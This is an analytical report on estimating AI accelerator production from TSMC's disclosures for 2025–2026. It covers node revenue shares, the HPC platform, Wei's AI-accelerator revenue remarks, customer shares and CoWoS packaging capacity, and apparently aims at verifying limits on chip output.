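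Volume seems to have mattered more than price in the second quarter. Qasim and Tyagi (2026) report in *TSMC postQ* that wafer shipments were 4.8% above the average analyst forecast, while average wafer prices were below it. The factories ran at 96.6% of capacity, about four percentage points above forecast. Prices could still have been higher than a year earlier, however, and the comparison covers all nodes together.

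Wedbush's production estimate could also be too low, or TSMC could have sold some 3 nm wafers from stock in the third quarter, since its inventory had grown earlier in the year. These explanations could all be partly true. A reasonable working range for the quarter is 500,000 to 700,000 3 nm wafers, which corresponds to average prices of about $26,500 down to $19,000 per wafer. The central estimate of 663,000 is in the upper part of that range and is more likely to be too high than too low if prices have risen since 2025.

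No comparable production estimate exists for 5 nm. Dividing revenue by Epoch AI's wafer prices gives 592,000 to 703,000 wafers, and a general price rise would lower both figures.

### Checking against total wafer shipments

TSMC publishes the number of wafers it sells only as a total for all nodes, in its quarterly management report. The total is in 12-inch equivalents, so an 8-inch wafer counts as about 0.44 of a wafer.

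TSMC reports shipping 12.91 million wafers in 2024 and 15.02 million in 2025. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026) gives 15.94 million for the twelve months to March 2026, which agrees with the quarterly figures.

Estimates for individual nodes have to fit within TSMC's total shipments, which were 3.96 million wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the 3 nm and 5 nm families add up to 976,000 wafers, about a quarter of the total, though those families brought in 63% of wafer revenue. That would leave 2.99 million wafers to account for the other $10.6 billion, an average of about $3,550 each, which is believable for a mix of 7 nm wafers and much older, cheaper ones.

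The check is weak because there are so many cheaper wafers. The 3 nm and 5 nm families account for 895,000 wafers at Epoch AI's high prices and 1.10 million at its low prices, 23% more, but the average price of the remaining wafers only changes from about $3,460 to $3,710. Outsiders don't know that average well enough to tell which figure is right. The check would expose a gross mistake, such as pricing advanced wafers at $5,000, which would leave only about 340,000 wafers for all other nodes combined.

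The estimate of 1.3 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers for the third quarter of 2026 equals 31% of the 4.17 million wafers of all kinds that TSMC shipped in the first quarter. The estimate therefore fits within TSMC's total shipments even if they did not grow between the two quarters.

Changes in total shipments do not reliably track advanced production either. Total shipments fell by 3.0% from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, while Epoch AI's combined count for 3 nm and 5 nm rose by about 3%.

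### Why the node split has become a poorer guide to AI

Until recently, the 5 nm share of TSMC's revenue roughly indicated AI chip production. Nvidia's main accelerator generations in 2024 and 2025, Hopper and Blackwell, used processes in the 5 nm family. heise online noted in October 2025 that the 5 nm figure also included AMD's MI300 accelerators. The 3 nm family was mostly used for other products at the time, and heise online named Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek as its presumed largest customers.

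The 3 nm share of revenue seemed to follow the phone season. It rose from 23% in the third quarter of 2025 to 28% in the fourth, then fell to 25% in the first quarter of 2026. An analyst could reasonably link a rise in 3 nm to phones and a rise in 5 nm to AI.

Even then, the 5 nm percentage was only an indication of AI chip output, because TSMC also makes phone and computer processors on the 5 nm family and some accelerators already used 3 nm. According to Epoch AI, the four large accelerator designers used only about 10% of advanced logic capacity in 2025, so most wafers in the two families went into other products.

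The pattern changed in 2026, when the 3 nm share of revenue rose to 30% in the second quarter, outside the usual phone season, and to 33% in the third. TrendForce links 3 nm growth in the second half to Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, and also mentions strong orders from AMD and Broadcom. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, developed with Broadcom, also uses 3 nm.

Some phone chips have moved on to 2 nm. 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, reports that the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which Apple introduced in September 2026, contain a 2 nm processor. 郑 reports that Wei said demand for 2 nm comes from smartphones, high-performance computing and AI, and heise online expected AMD to use the node for both its Epyc server processors and its Instinct accelerators.

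| Process family | AI accelerators | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm, including 4 nm | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, AMD MI300 | Older phone and computer processors |
| 3 nm | Nvidia Rubin, OpenAI Jalapeño | Chips from Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek |
| 2 nm | AMD Instinct (expected) | iPhone 18 Pro processor, AMD Epyc (expected) |

By the third quarter of 2026, treating 5 nm as the AI node had become misleading. 5 nm revenue fell slightly from the previous quarter, from about $11.4 billion to $11.3 billion, while 3 nm revenue rose by 28%, from about $10.4 billion to $13.3 billion. High-performance computing revenue grew by 22% and smartphone revenue by only 10%, but an analyst who relied on 5 nm revenue to track AI chips would have concluded that AI production had stalled during a strong season for phones.

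Treating 3 nm as the new AI node would not solve the problem. The additional $2.9 billion of 3 nm revenue corresponds to about 144,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Those wafers could have become Rubin accelerators, server processors, laptop chips or phone chips without changing the revenue percentages by node. Apple's move to 2 nm may free some 3 nm capacity for accelerators, but other phone chips still need 3 nm.

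The mix of phone and AI chips will probably change again with A16, the process after 2 nm. TrendForce cites reports that Apple and Nvidia will be among the first A16 customers and that Nvidia plans to use the process for Feynman, a later accelerator generation. If so, revenue from even the newest node would include both phone and AI chips.

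## Separating AI chips from the high-performance computing share

TSMC also divides its net revenue by market, into what it calls platforms. The largest is high-performance computing (HPC), which includes AI accelerators. Smartphones, cars, digital consumer electronics and the Internet of Things (small connected devices) have their own platforms. Phone processors therefore don't count toward HPC revenue, even when TSMC makes them on the same process node as accelerators. This makes HPC revenue a better guide to AI chips than the node percentages.

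On some earnings calls, chairman C.C. Wei also gives a narrower figure, the share of revenue from AI accelerators. This is the closest TSMC comes to disclosing its AI chip output, but he gives only an approximate share, such as "high-teens percent", usually for a whole year.

### What the HPC platform contains

TSMC's annual reports list the end products in high-performance computing (HPC) as personal computers, tablets, servers, game consoles and mobile network base stations. TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* (2025) describes a similar mix, from entry-level laptop processors and custom console chips to data-center CPUs and accelerators. The name is misleading because the category includes cheap laptop processors but not the processors in expensive phones.

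Some HPC chips used in AI data centers are not accelerators. Server CPUs prepare data and run ordinary software, and networking chips carry data between accelerators. Another example is the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of an HBM stack. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei mentioned HBM base dies among the HPC and AI products that use 3 nm. Sales of all these chips tend to rise when companies build AI data centers, but not in a fixed ratio to the number of accelerators.

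### How the HPC share has changed

TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) put HPC at 57% of revenue. A year later the share was 68%, according to 郑. The table multiplies each quarter's share by net revenue to give HPC revenue in US dollars.

| Quarter | HPC share | HPC revenue (US$ billion) | Smartphone share | Smartphone revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
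| Q3 2025 | 57% | 18.9 | 30% | 9.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 55% | 18.6 | 32% | 10.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 61% | 21.9 | 26% | 9.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 66% | 26.5 | 22% | 8.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | 31.8 | 21% | 9.8 |

HPC's share of TSMC's revenue rose mainly because HPC revenue grew, not because other platforms shrank. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, HPC revenue rose by 68%, while smartphone revenue stayed almost the same. HPC accounted for about $12.9 billion of the $13.6 billion increase in TSMC's quarterly revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, HPC brought in roughly $80 billion, more than in all of 2025.

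Comparing single quarters still needs care. HPC revenue was flat in the third quarter of 2025 while TSMC's total revenue in NT dollars rose by 6%, which implies that HPC's share had been about 60% in the second quarter before dipping to 57% in the third. Measuring from the third quarter therefore makes the later increase look larger. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the share rose by about six percentage points.

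TSMC's growth rates for each platform also seem to be in NT dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, HPC's share of revenue rose from 66% to 68%, and total revenue rose by 17.6% in NT dollars or 16.2% in US dollars. The rounded shares give HPC growth of about 21% in NT dollars and 20% in US dollars, and TSMC reported 22%. The gap between the two growth rates is wider for the first quarter of 2026, when the same calculation gives 20% in NT dollars, which is the figure TSMC reported, and 18% in US dollars.

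Growth in HPC revenue probably understates the growth of data-center chips in 2026, because TSMC counts PC processors in the same category. In April, Wei said higher memory prices had left the PC and smartphone markets "a little bit softer". If revenue from PC chips fell or grew more slowly than the HPC total, revenue from the rest of the platform grew faster than that total. The faster growth could have come from accelerators, server CPUs, networking chips, or a combination of them.

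### From "server AI processors" to "AI accelerators"

TSMC has changed what its narrower AI figure covers. On its July 2023 earnings call, the company said that "server AI processors" made up about 6% of revenue. It defined these as CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators that perform training or inference (running a trained model). In April 2024, it added that the figure excluded networking chips and chips that run AI on phones and other devices.

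In January 2025, TSMC replaced this measure with "AI accelerators", which it defined as AI GPUs, AI ASICs and HBM controllers for training and inference in data centers. An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of task, such as Google's TPU. The new definition dropped CPUs and added HBM controllers, which are part of the memory stack. EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) reports that Wei confirmed in October 2026 that the measure excludes server CPUs.

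| Type of chip | In HPC? | In "server AI processors" (2023–2024)? | In "AI accelerators" (since 2025)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center AI GPUs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Custom AI chips for data centers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HBM controllers | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| CPUs used for AI in servers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Networking chips | Yes | No | Not listed |
| PC and console processors | Yes | No | No |

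The change of definition seems to have had little effect on the figure for 2024. In October 2024, TSMC expected server AI processors to supply a mid-teens percentage of that year's revenue. Three months later, it said AI accelerators had supplied "close to mid-teens". These phrases are too vague to rule out a difference of one percentage point, or about $0.9 billion of 2024 revenue.

Because the definition includes HBM controllers, AI revenue can rise faster than the number of accelerators. Revenue per accelerator rises if designers put more memory stacks in each one, or if memory makers buy more of their base dies from TSMC. The definition also doesn't settle some borderline cases. For example, AMD's MI300A combines CPU and GPU dies in one package, and it is unclear whether TSMC counts the CPU dies as part of an AI accelerator.

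It is also unclear how much packaging revenue the figure includes. The Next Platform's *TSMC Is Running Ahead Of Forecasts On AI Growth* describes it as revenue from etching and packaging accelerators. If that is right, an analyst must subtract the packaging revenue before dividing by a wafer price.

### AI accelerator revenue in 2025

On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI accelerators accounted for a "high-teens percent" of total revenue in 2025. The company's revenue that year was $122 billion, and HPC made up 58% of it. If "high-teens" means 17% to 19%, the calculation is:

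AI accelerator revenue = $122 billion × 17% to 19% = $20.7 billion to $23.2 billion

HPC revenue = $122 billion × 58% = $70.8 billion

AI accelerators' fraction of HPC = 29% to 33%

About 30% of HPC revenue came from AI accelerators. The other HPC chips brought in $48 billion to $50 billion, more than the $35 billion from smartphones. Counting all HPC revenue as AI revenue would have overstated AI revenue by a factor of three or more.

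TSMC's revenue grew by 35.9% in 2025, so it was about $90 billion in 2024. By the same method, if "close to mid-teens" means 14% to 15% of that, AI accelerators brought in $12.6 billion to $13.5 billion in 2024. This implies that their revenue grew by 53% to 84% in 2025. In January 2025 TSMC had forecast that it would double, so growth apparently fell somewhat short, although total revenue grew faster than the company had expected at the start of the year.

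Most of the growth in HPC revenue in 2025 came from chips other than AI accelerators. HPC revenue rose by 48% in NT dollars, or about 53% (roughly $24.5 billion) in US dollars. AI accelerators contributed $7 billion to $11 billion of that increase. Revenue from the rest of HPC grew by 40% to 55%, which is surprisingly fast for a group that includes PC and console processors. Some of that growth may have come from CPUs and networking chips for AI data centers, but TSMC doesn't publish enough detail to separate them from PC chips, so it's hard to tell how much.

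### What the growth forecasts can and cannot show

TSMC's long-term forecasts for AI revenue have changed along with its definitions.

| Earnings call | Latest share of revenue | Growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | About 6% | Close to 50% a year for five years |
| April 2024 | Low teens expected for 2024 | 50% a year for five years |
| January 2025 | Close to mid-teens for 2024 | Mid-40s percent a year, 2024–2029 |
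| October 2025 | – | "A little bit better" than mid-40s |
| January 2026 | High teens for 2025 | Mid-to-high 50s percent a year, 2024–2029 |
| July 2026 | – | Stronger than before, with no number |
| October 2026 | – | Probably higher than mid-to-high 50s |

TSMC's growth forecast fell from 50% to the mid-40s in January 2025, but the new forecast started from a much larger base because revenue from AI chips had more than tripled in 2024. The lower rate therefore did not mean that TSMC had become more pessimistic. In October 2025, Wei still expected growth in the mid-40s or higher despite limited access to the Chinese market, where Nvidia's sales were restricted (TrendForce, 2025).

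In July 2026, Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked whether TSMC would raise the forecast again. Wei answered that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger", according to LSEG's transcript. He said the number kept increasing, so the company did not know what to give. In October he would still say only that the January forecast was probably too low.

All of these forecasts are compound annual growth rates, the constant yearly rates that would lead from the starting figure to the final one. Small changes in the rate have large effects over five years. From $13 billion in 2024, AI accelerator revenue would grow 6.4-fold to $83 billion in 2029 at 45% a year, and 9.5-fold to $124 billion at 57%.

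The rate barely constrains the years in between. The next table shows three hypothetical paths from about $22 billion in 2025 to $124 billion in 2029, all equally consistent with TSMC's January 2026 forecast.

| Path | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start (US$ billion) | 22 | 44 | 62 | 88 | 124 |
| Steady growth (US$ billion) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 80 | 124 |
| Slow start (US$ billion) | 22 | 30 | 48 | 77 | 124 |

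Revenue in 2026 is almost 50% higher on the fast path than on the slow one. A chipmaker could therefore declare 2026 output matching either path without contradicting the forecast. Even a revised forecast would not show which path is correct, because TSMC might raise it after unexpectedly high sales this year or after new orders for 2028.

TSMC's company-wide forecast shows how quickly such rates go out of date. In January 2026 it expected total revenue to grow by close to 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, from $90 billion to about $275 billion. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that by October TSMC expected growth of about 44% in 2026 alone. That would bring revenue to $176 billion, and growth of only 16% a year would then reach the 2029 figure.

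### Large customers as a cross-check

Accounting rules require TSMC to report the revenue from any customer that provides at least 10% of its total, but not to name the customer. Its 2024 accounts showed one customer at 22% and another at 12%, widely understood to be Apple and Nvidia. TrendForce put Nvidia's share at 19% for 2025.

Nvidia's 19% comes to about $23.2 billion, which is as much as the top of the range for all designers' AI accelerators. Other designers also bought accelerators from TSMC in 2025, so Nvidia must have spent part of its $23.2 billion on other chips, presumably products such as graphics chips for gaming PCs, server CPUs and networking chips.

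The size of that remainder depends on how much of TSMC's revenue came from other designers' accelerators. If they brought in 4%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and all accelerators brought in 18%, then Nvidia's accelerators brought in 14%. The other five percentage points of Nvidia's share, or about $6 billion, would come from its other chips. Treating all of Nvidia's purchases as accelerators would then overstate TSMC's revenue from Nvidia's accelerators by more than a third.

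The change from 2024 to 2025 suggests the same thing. Nvidia's purchases rose by about $12 billion, from roughly $11 billion to $23 billion, while revenue from all AI accelerators rose by between $7 billion and $11 billion. Even if Nvidia accounted for all of that increase, its purchases of other chips would also have risen. But the gap is small enough that rounding could explain some of it, and TSMC did not confirm that the 19% customer was Nvidia.

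Apple's share doesn't match any single platform either, because its iPhone processors are smartphone chips but its Mac processors would fall under HPC, where TSMC puts personal computers. An analyst therefore can't subtract a customer's share from a platform's share to find what others bought without knowing how that customer's orders were divided between platforms.

The customer figures are most useful for capping how much one company could have bought from TSMC. If Nvidia declared buying $30 billion of accelerators from TSMC in 2025, the 19% share would show that the declared amount was too high. An understated amount would be harder to detect, because Nvidia could attribute the difference to gaming or networking chips. The figures are also published only once a year, after the year has ended.

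TSMC's customer disclosures omit designers below the 10% threshold and companies that buy through someone else. If Broadcom places the orders for OpenAI's Jalapeño, for example, TSMC would record the revenue under Broadcom. In July 2026, Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, said that TSMC's five largest customers seemed to be taking a larger share than ever. Wei replied that he wasn't concerned and that there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry". Those new players won't appear in the customer disclosures if they stay below the threshold.

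### CPUs for AI agents

The difference between HPC and AI accelerators became more important in 2026 because AI data centers began to need more CPUs. AI agents may search files, run programs and call other services, and CPUs do much of that work. In July, Wei described a "resurgence in the role of CPUs in AI data centers" and said it added to the demand for accelerators. He also said that almost all CPU designers were TSMC customers, whether they used the x86, Arm or RISC-V instruction set.

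When Chan asked about the AI growth forecast on the same call, investor relations director Jeff Su restated the question and also asked whether TSMC's definition of AI accelerators covered this new demand. Wei answered only the part about growth. In October he settled the point by saying that the measure excludes server CPUs. 张 reports that Wei's prepared remarks that day also treated networking chips and CPUs for agents as separate sources of demand.

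TSMC's AI figure excludes CPUs, which helps a verifier if an agreement covers only accelerators. The figure then stays closer to the declared quantity because a boom in server CPU sales doesn't inflate it. But TSMC gives the figure so rarely that an analyst must usually estimate accelerator revenue from HPC revenue, which also includes CPUs. That estimate becomes less accurate as CPU sales grow.

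Suppose TSMC switches 50,000 wafers in a quarter from server CPUs to accelerators on the same 3 nm process. At $20,000 per wafer, that moves $1 billion from one product to the other. Apart from revenue for the extra packaging that accelerators need, HPC revenue and the 3 nm share would stay the same. Such a switch is realistic, because Wei said in July that CPUs and accelerators use the same kind of leading-edge technology and that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers between them.

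TSMC's HPC revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $31.8 billion. Estimates of the AI accelerator share depend heavily on how revenue from the other HPC chips changed.

| Assumption about the rest of HPC | AI accelerator revenue (US$ billion) | Share of TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| It grew as fast as accelerators after 2025 | 9–10 | 20–22% |
| It was 50% above its 2025 quarterly average | About 13.5 | About 29% |
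| It stayed at its 2025 quarterly average | 19–20 | 41–43% |

The last row is probably too high, because CPUs and networking chips were selling well and the rest of HPC had already grown quickly in 2025. The first row could be too low if weak PC sales held back the other chips while accelerator production sped up. A share of about 30% is a reasonable middle estimate for the quarter, but 20% or 40% would also fit the published HPC figure.

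TSMC's next call, in January 2027, may narrow this range, because on its January calls in 2025 and 2026 the company gave AI accelerators' share of the previous year's revenue. If total revenue for 2026 is about $176 billion and TSMC gives the share as, for example, "mid-twenties percent," AI accelerator revenue would be roughly $42 billion to $46 billion, provided that TSMC has not changed the definition again.

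## What TSMC says about CoWoS packaging capacity

A 3 nm wafer can become phone chips, server CPUs or accelerators, but most CoWoS wafers go into accelerators because few other products need so much fast memory so close to the processor. According to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's component estimates, the four large accelerator designers took about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, compared with about 10% of advanced logic capacity. Estimating AI output from packaging would therefore require far less correction for other products than estimating it from node or HPC revenue.

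TSMC publishes no packaging figure in wafers. It has only made remarks about packaging on earnings calls, mostly in reply to analysts who wanted a number and didn't get one.

### What TSMC has said since 2023

The table sorts these remarks by how useful they are to an analyst. A level is a quantity at a given time, a growth rate compares quantities at two times, and a mood describes how short supply is without giving a number.

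| Call | What TSMC said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | CoWoS capacity would roughly double, with supply tight until about the end of 2024 | Growth rate |
| October 2024 | Capacity would more than double in 2024 and probably double again in 2025, which still wouldn't be enough | Growth rate and mood |
| October 2025 | Capacity would increase in 2026, by an amount TSMC would probably give the next year | Mood |
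| January 2026 | Advanced packaging was slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025 | Level, in revenue |
| April 2026 | Packaging capacity was "very tight also" | Mood |
| July 2026 | Packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth | Mood |
| October 2026 | TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages | Level, in package size |

None of these is a level of capacity, and the growth rates stop at 2025. On the October 2025 call, Gokul Hariharan, an analyst at JPMorgan, reminded Wei that he had talked about doubling CoWoS capacity the year before, and asked for the equivalent for 2026. Wei replied that TSMC was working to narrow the gap between supply and demand and would probably give "the real number" in the new year. TSMC did not give it on the January call.

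TSMC's descriptions of how tight capacity is are hard to use because the wording barely changes from call to call. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS was most stretched around the start of 2025 and eased from the second quarter, as TSMC added capacity. Wei was still calling both wafer and packaging capacity very tight that October, so someone following only the calls would have missed the easing.

Wei's remark in July 2026 is more informative than the others. In January he had said that TSMC's wafer supply was the bottleneck for AI. Six months later, according to LSEG's transcript, he said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". If packaging was the limit, TSMC's packaging lines were presumably full and their output was close to their capacity, so an estimate of packaging capacity is also a fair estimate of how many accelerators TSMC could finish, regardless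 of its wafer output.

There are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Wei was answering a question about a competing packaging technology, and he said he welcomed it because of a shortage at TSMC. Wafers were also still scarce. 郑 reports that in October Wei said the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow. Packaging and wafers may have alternated as the main limit on output.

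TSMC also shows growth rates at its technology symposia, where it presents its plans to customers. On the July call, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs quoted two of these rates, both for logic wafers: about 70% a year for the 2 nm family from 2026 to 2028, and 25% a year for 3 nm and 5 nm together from 2022 to 2027. Wei commented only that the figure "now is bigger". The symposium information on packaging that came up on the call was a plan for larger packages, of 14 reticles and more.

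### Packaging's share of revenue

On a January 2026 call, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how much advanced packaging had contributed to TSMC's revenue. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said it was about 8% in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and he expected a low-teens percentage in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 figures here are the ones TSMC corrected in the transcript after the call, so same-day news reports may give different ones.

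Converting the shares to dollars gives:

| Year | TSMC's revenue (US$ billion) | Packaging share | Packaging revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 90 | About 8% | About 7.2 |
| 2025 | 122 | 10% to 10.5% | 12.2–12.8 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 176 | 11% to 13% | 19–23 |

The ranges for 2025 and 2026 are interpretations of "slightly over 10%" and "low-teens". The last row also assumes that Huang's January forecast of the share still holds, although TSMC has since raised its revenue growth forecast from about 30% to about 44%.

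These figures set an upper limit on CoWoS output. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $12,000 per wafer for CoWoS-S, the older version with a single silicon interposer, and $17,000 for CoWoS-L, which joins the dies with smaller silicon bridges and which Nvidia uses for Blackwell. At those prices, 2025's packaging revenue of $12.8 billion would have paid for about 750,000 wafers (63,000 a month) if it had all come from CoWoS-L, or about 1.07 million (89,000 a month) if it had all come from CoWoS-S. The true number must be below the limit for the actual mix, because "advanced packaging" includes methods other than CoWoS.

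Epoch AI's figures imply that about 640,000 CoWoS wafers were supplied in 2025. At Epoch's two prices, those wafers would have brought in between $7.7 billion and $10.9 billion, or 60% to 90% of TSMC's packaging revenue. That share is plausible, but the wafer count could still be off by a fairly large amount. Nobody outside TSMC knows how much its other packaging methods bring in.

Packaging revenue also depends on both price and quantity, as logic wafer revenue does. A customer that moves from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L pays about 42% more per wafer, so revenue can grow quickly even if the number of wafers hardly changes.

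If packaging's share of revenue is two percentage points higher in 2026 than in 2025, the wafer share must be lower. The wafer share in the third quarter could then have been closer to 84% than to the 86% assumed in the node calculation, which would lower all of that calculation's logic wafer counts by a little over 2%.

### Chaining the growth rates

A growth rate says nothing about quantity until someone supplies a starting level. With one, successive rates can be multiplied together:

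Capacity at the end of 2025 = capacity at the end of 2023 × growth in 2024 × growth in 2025

The starting level has to come from sources outside TSMC. Epoch AI uses year-end estimates from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DIGITIMES, and puts capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Doubling that range twice gives the middle column below.

| Date | Chained from TSMC's statements (wafers a month) | Outside estimates (wafers a month) |
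|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 (starting level) | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 26,000–32,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 52,000–64,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | No growth rate given | 90,000–110,000 |

The chained result for 2025 is about 17% too low at the midpoint, and most of the error comes from 2024. The outside estimates imply that capacity grew 2.6-fold that year, which is consistent with "more than double" but higher than the phrase suggests. They imply that it grew 1.9-fold in 2025, close to the doubling TSMC had predicted. Doubling the capacity at the end of 2024 gives 70,000 to 80,000, which overlaps with the outside range for 2025.

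The chain therefore gives a lower bound on capacity. Provided that TSMC met its plans, it would have ruled out 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but it could not have distinguished 65,000 from 75,000. Any error in the starting level also carries through to later estimates. The top of the 2023 range is 23% above the bottom, and the gap is still 23% after two doublings.

It is also unclear whether TSMC meant a doubling of the monthly rate at the end of the year or of the total for the whole year. These grow at different speeds during a steep expansion. If capacity rose in a straight line between the midpoints of the outside estimates, TSMC could have packaged about 310,000 wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025. The annual total would have risen by 107%, but the year-end rate by only 87%.

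The agreement between the two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts who estimate CoWoS capacity listen to TSMC's calls, and a promise to double capacity probably influences their estimates. They may also use other sources, such as equipment suppliers and chip designers, but they rarely publish enough to show how much weight they give each one.

### How far the estimates for 2026 differ

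Without a growth rate from TSMC, the chain stops at the end of 2025. The outside estimates that Epoch AI collected for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. Depending on the starting figure for the end of 2025, they imply growth of between 20% (from 75,000 to 90,000) and 69% (from 65,000 to 110,000).

Packaging revenue narrows this only slightly. The dollar figures above imply that it will grow by roughly 50% to 90% in 2026. That is consistent with the midpoints of the outside estimates, which imply about 58% more total capacity than in 2025, but it is also consistent with capacity growing by 40% and the rest of the revenue growth coming from the move to more expensive packages.

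TSMC's construction plans don't show how much CoWoS capacity it will have. In October 2026 Wei said the company would build 13 factories in Taiwan over the next few years, as 张 reports, but that number includes both advanced wafer factories and packaging plants. The capital budget also groups packaging with testing and mask-making.

### From packaging wafers to accelerators

Once an analyst has a number of CoWoS wafers, the conversion to accelerators is short:

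Accelerators = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Yield is the smaller problem. Epoch AI estimates it at 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, which Hopper, Google's TPUs, AMD's accelerators and Amazon's Trainium use. CoWoS-L's yield started lower and improved after a mask change in late 2024, but Epoch AI still assumes it is somewhat lower than CoWoS-S's. An analyst who assumed a 98% yield when the true figure was 90% would overestimate the number of accelerators by about 9%.

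The number of packages per wafer varies much more. To calculate this for each accelerator, Epoch AI adds up the areas of the logic dies and the HBM stacks, at 11 by 11 mm per stack, estimates the size of the interposer beneath them, and calculates how many interposers fit on a round 300 mm wafer.

Its published totals allow a rough estimate of accelerators per wafer for Amazon's Trainium2. It estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, Google 81,000 and AMD 55,000. Subtracting these from the four designers' total leaves roughly 45,000 for Amazon, which shipped about 1.1 million Trainium2 accelerators that year. That is around 25 accelerators per wafer, although any errors in the other wafer figures carry over into Amazon's 45,000.

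Fewer packages fit on a wafer as the packages get larger. A reticle is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimeters, so a 3.5-reticle package covers about 3,000 square millimeters, the area of a square about 55 mm on each side. The next table shows how many packages would fit on a wafer with an unusable 3 mm rim if they were square and laid out in a regular grid with no gaps. Real counts will differ.

| Package size (reticles) | Limit from area alone | Square packages in a grid | Total package area per wafer (reticles) |
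|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 22 | 14 | 49 |
| 5.5 | 14 | 9 | 50 |
| 9.5 | 8 | 5 | 48 |
| 14 | 5 | 2 | 28 |

Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages with very good yield and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions.

Packaging capacity can therefore rise much faster than the number of accelerators. Suppose capacity grows from 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026, the midpoints of the outside estimates, and every package is 3.5 reticles in size at the start of the year.

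| Packages at the end of 2026 | Packages a month, before yield | Change from 980,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| All 3.5 reticles | 1,400,000 | +43% |
| Half the wafers 5.5 reticles | 1,150,000 | +17% |
| All 5.5 reticles | 900,000 | −8% |

So the same expansion could mean 43% more accelerators or 8% fewer. The starting point leaves out the smaller packages TSMC was also making in 2025, but the direction of the effect is right.

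This problem would affect an agreement that limited computing power less than one that limited the number of accelerators. In the table of package sizes, the total area per wafer hardly changes between 3.5 and 9.5 reticles, because each larger package holds more silicon and memory. The number of CoWoS wafers may therefore track computing power better than it tracks the number of accelerators, at least within one generation of chips.

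At 14 reticles, even more of the wafer goes unused, because large squares fit poorly on a round wafer. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel, partly to reduce this waste. In April 2026 Wei said TSMC was building a pilot line and expected production a couple of years later. Once panels are used for a meaningful share of accelerators, "wafers per month" will no longer describe packaging capacity, and any data series in that unit will need a conversion that TSMC may not provide.

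### Packaging outside TSMC

TSMC's packaging figures exclude accelerators that other companies package, even when TSMC made the logic dies. Some of that work goes to specialist packaging and testing firms (OSATs). Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC had to work with them because its own capacity was so tight. In October 2025 he had said that a large partner, which he didn't name, was already breaking ground on a plant in Arizona that would open before TSMC's own two packaging plants there. A year later, 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026) reported that TSMC had found another company to help with CoWoS, apparently the American foundry GlobalFoundries.

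How much this distorts an estimate depends on which steps the partner takes over. If TSMC still processes the interposer wafer and the partner only mounts the finished module on its substrate, the wafer still counts toward TSMC's capacity. If the partner does all the packaging, the accelerator counts toward TSMC's 3 nm or 5 nm revenue but not its packaging revenue or capacity.

Intel's EMIB-T has the same effect and could become larger. EMIB connects neighboring dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the package substrate, so it doesn't need a wafer-sized interposer. In April, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley suggested that this design suits very large packages better and said some customers were considering it. By July, Arthur Lai of Macquarie thought EMIB-T was attracting more interest.

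Wei said he welcomed the alternative because it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. TSMC therefore has a commercial reason to let other companies do the packaging while the shortage lasts.

For example, if Intel packaged 100,000 accelerators a month with TSMC's dies, that would free TSMC's CoWoS lines to process about 7,000 other wafers a month, at 14 packages per wafer. While demand exceeds supply, TSMC would use that capacity for other orders. Its packaging capacity and revenue would look the same, but total accelerator output would be 100,000 a month higher.

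The packaging work could also return to TSMC. An analyst asked in October whether TSMC would take over if a competitor failed to deliver, and 张 reports that Wei avoided a direct answer but said getting customers' products to market was the first priority. If TSMC did step in, its packaging output would jump without a matching rise in the world's supply of accelerators.

Some AI chips also bypass TSMC's wafer factories. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, pointed out in April that Samsung still made the LPU, a chip that Nvidia had added to its Rubin systems through an acquired business. Adjusting TSMC's packaging figures would not account for those chips.

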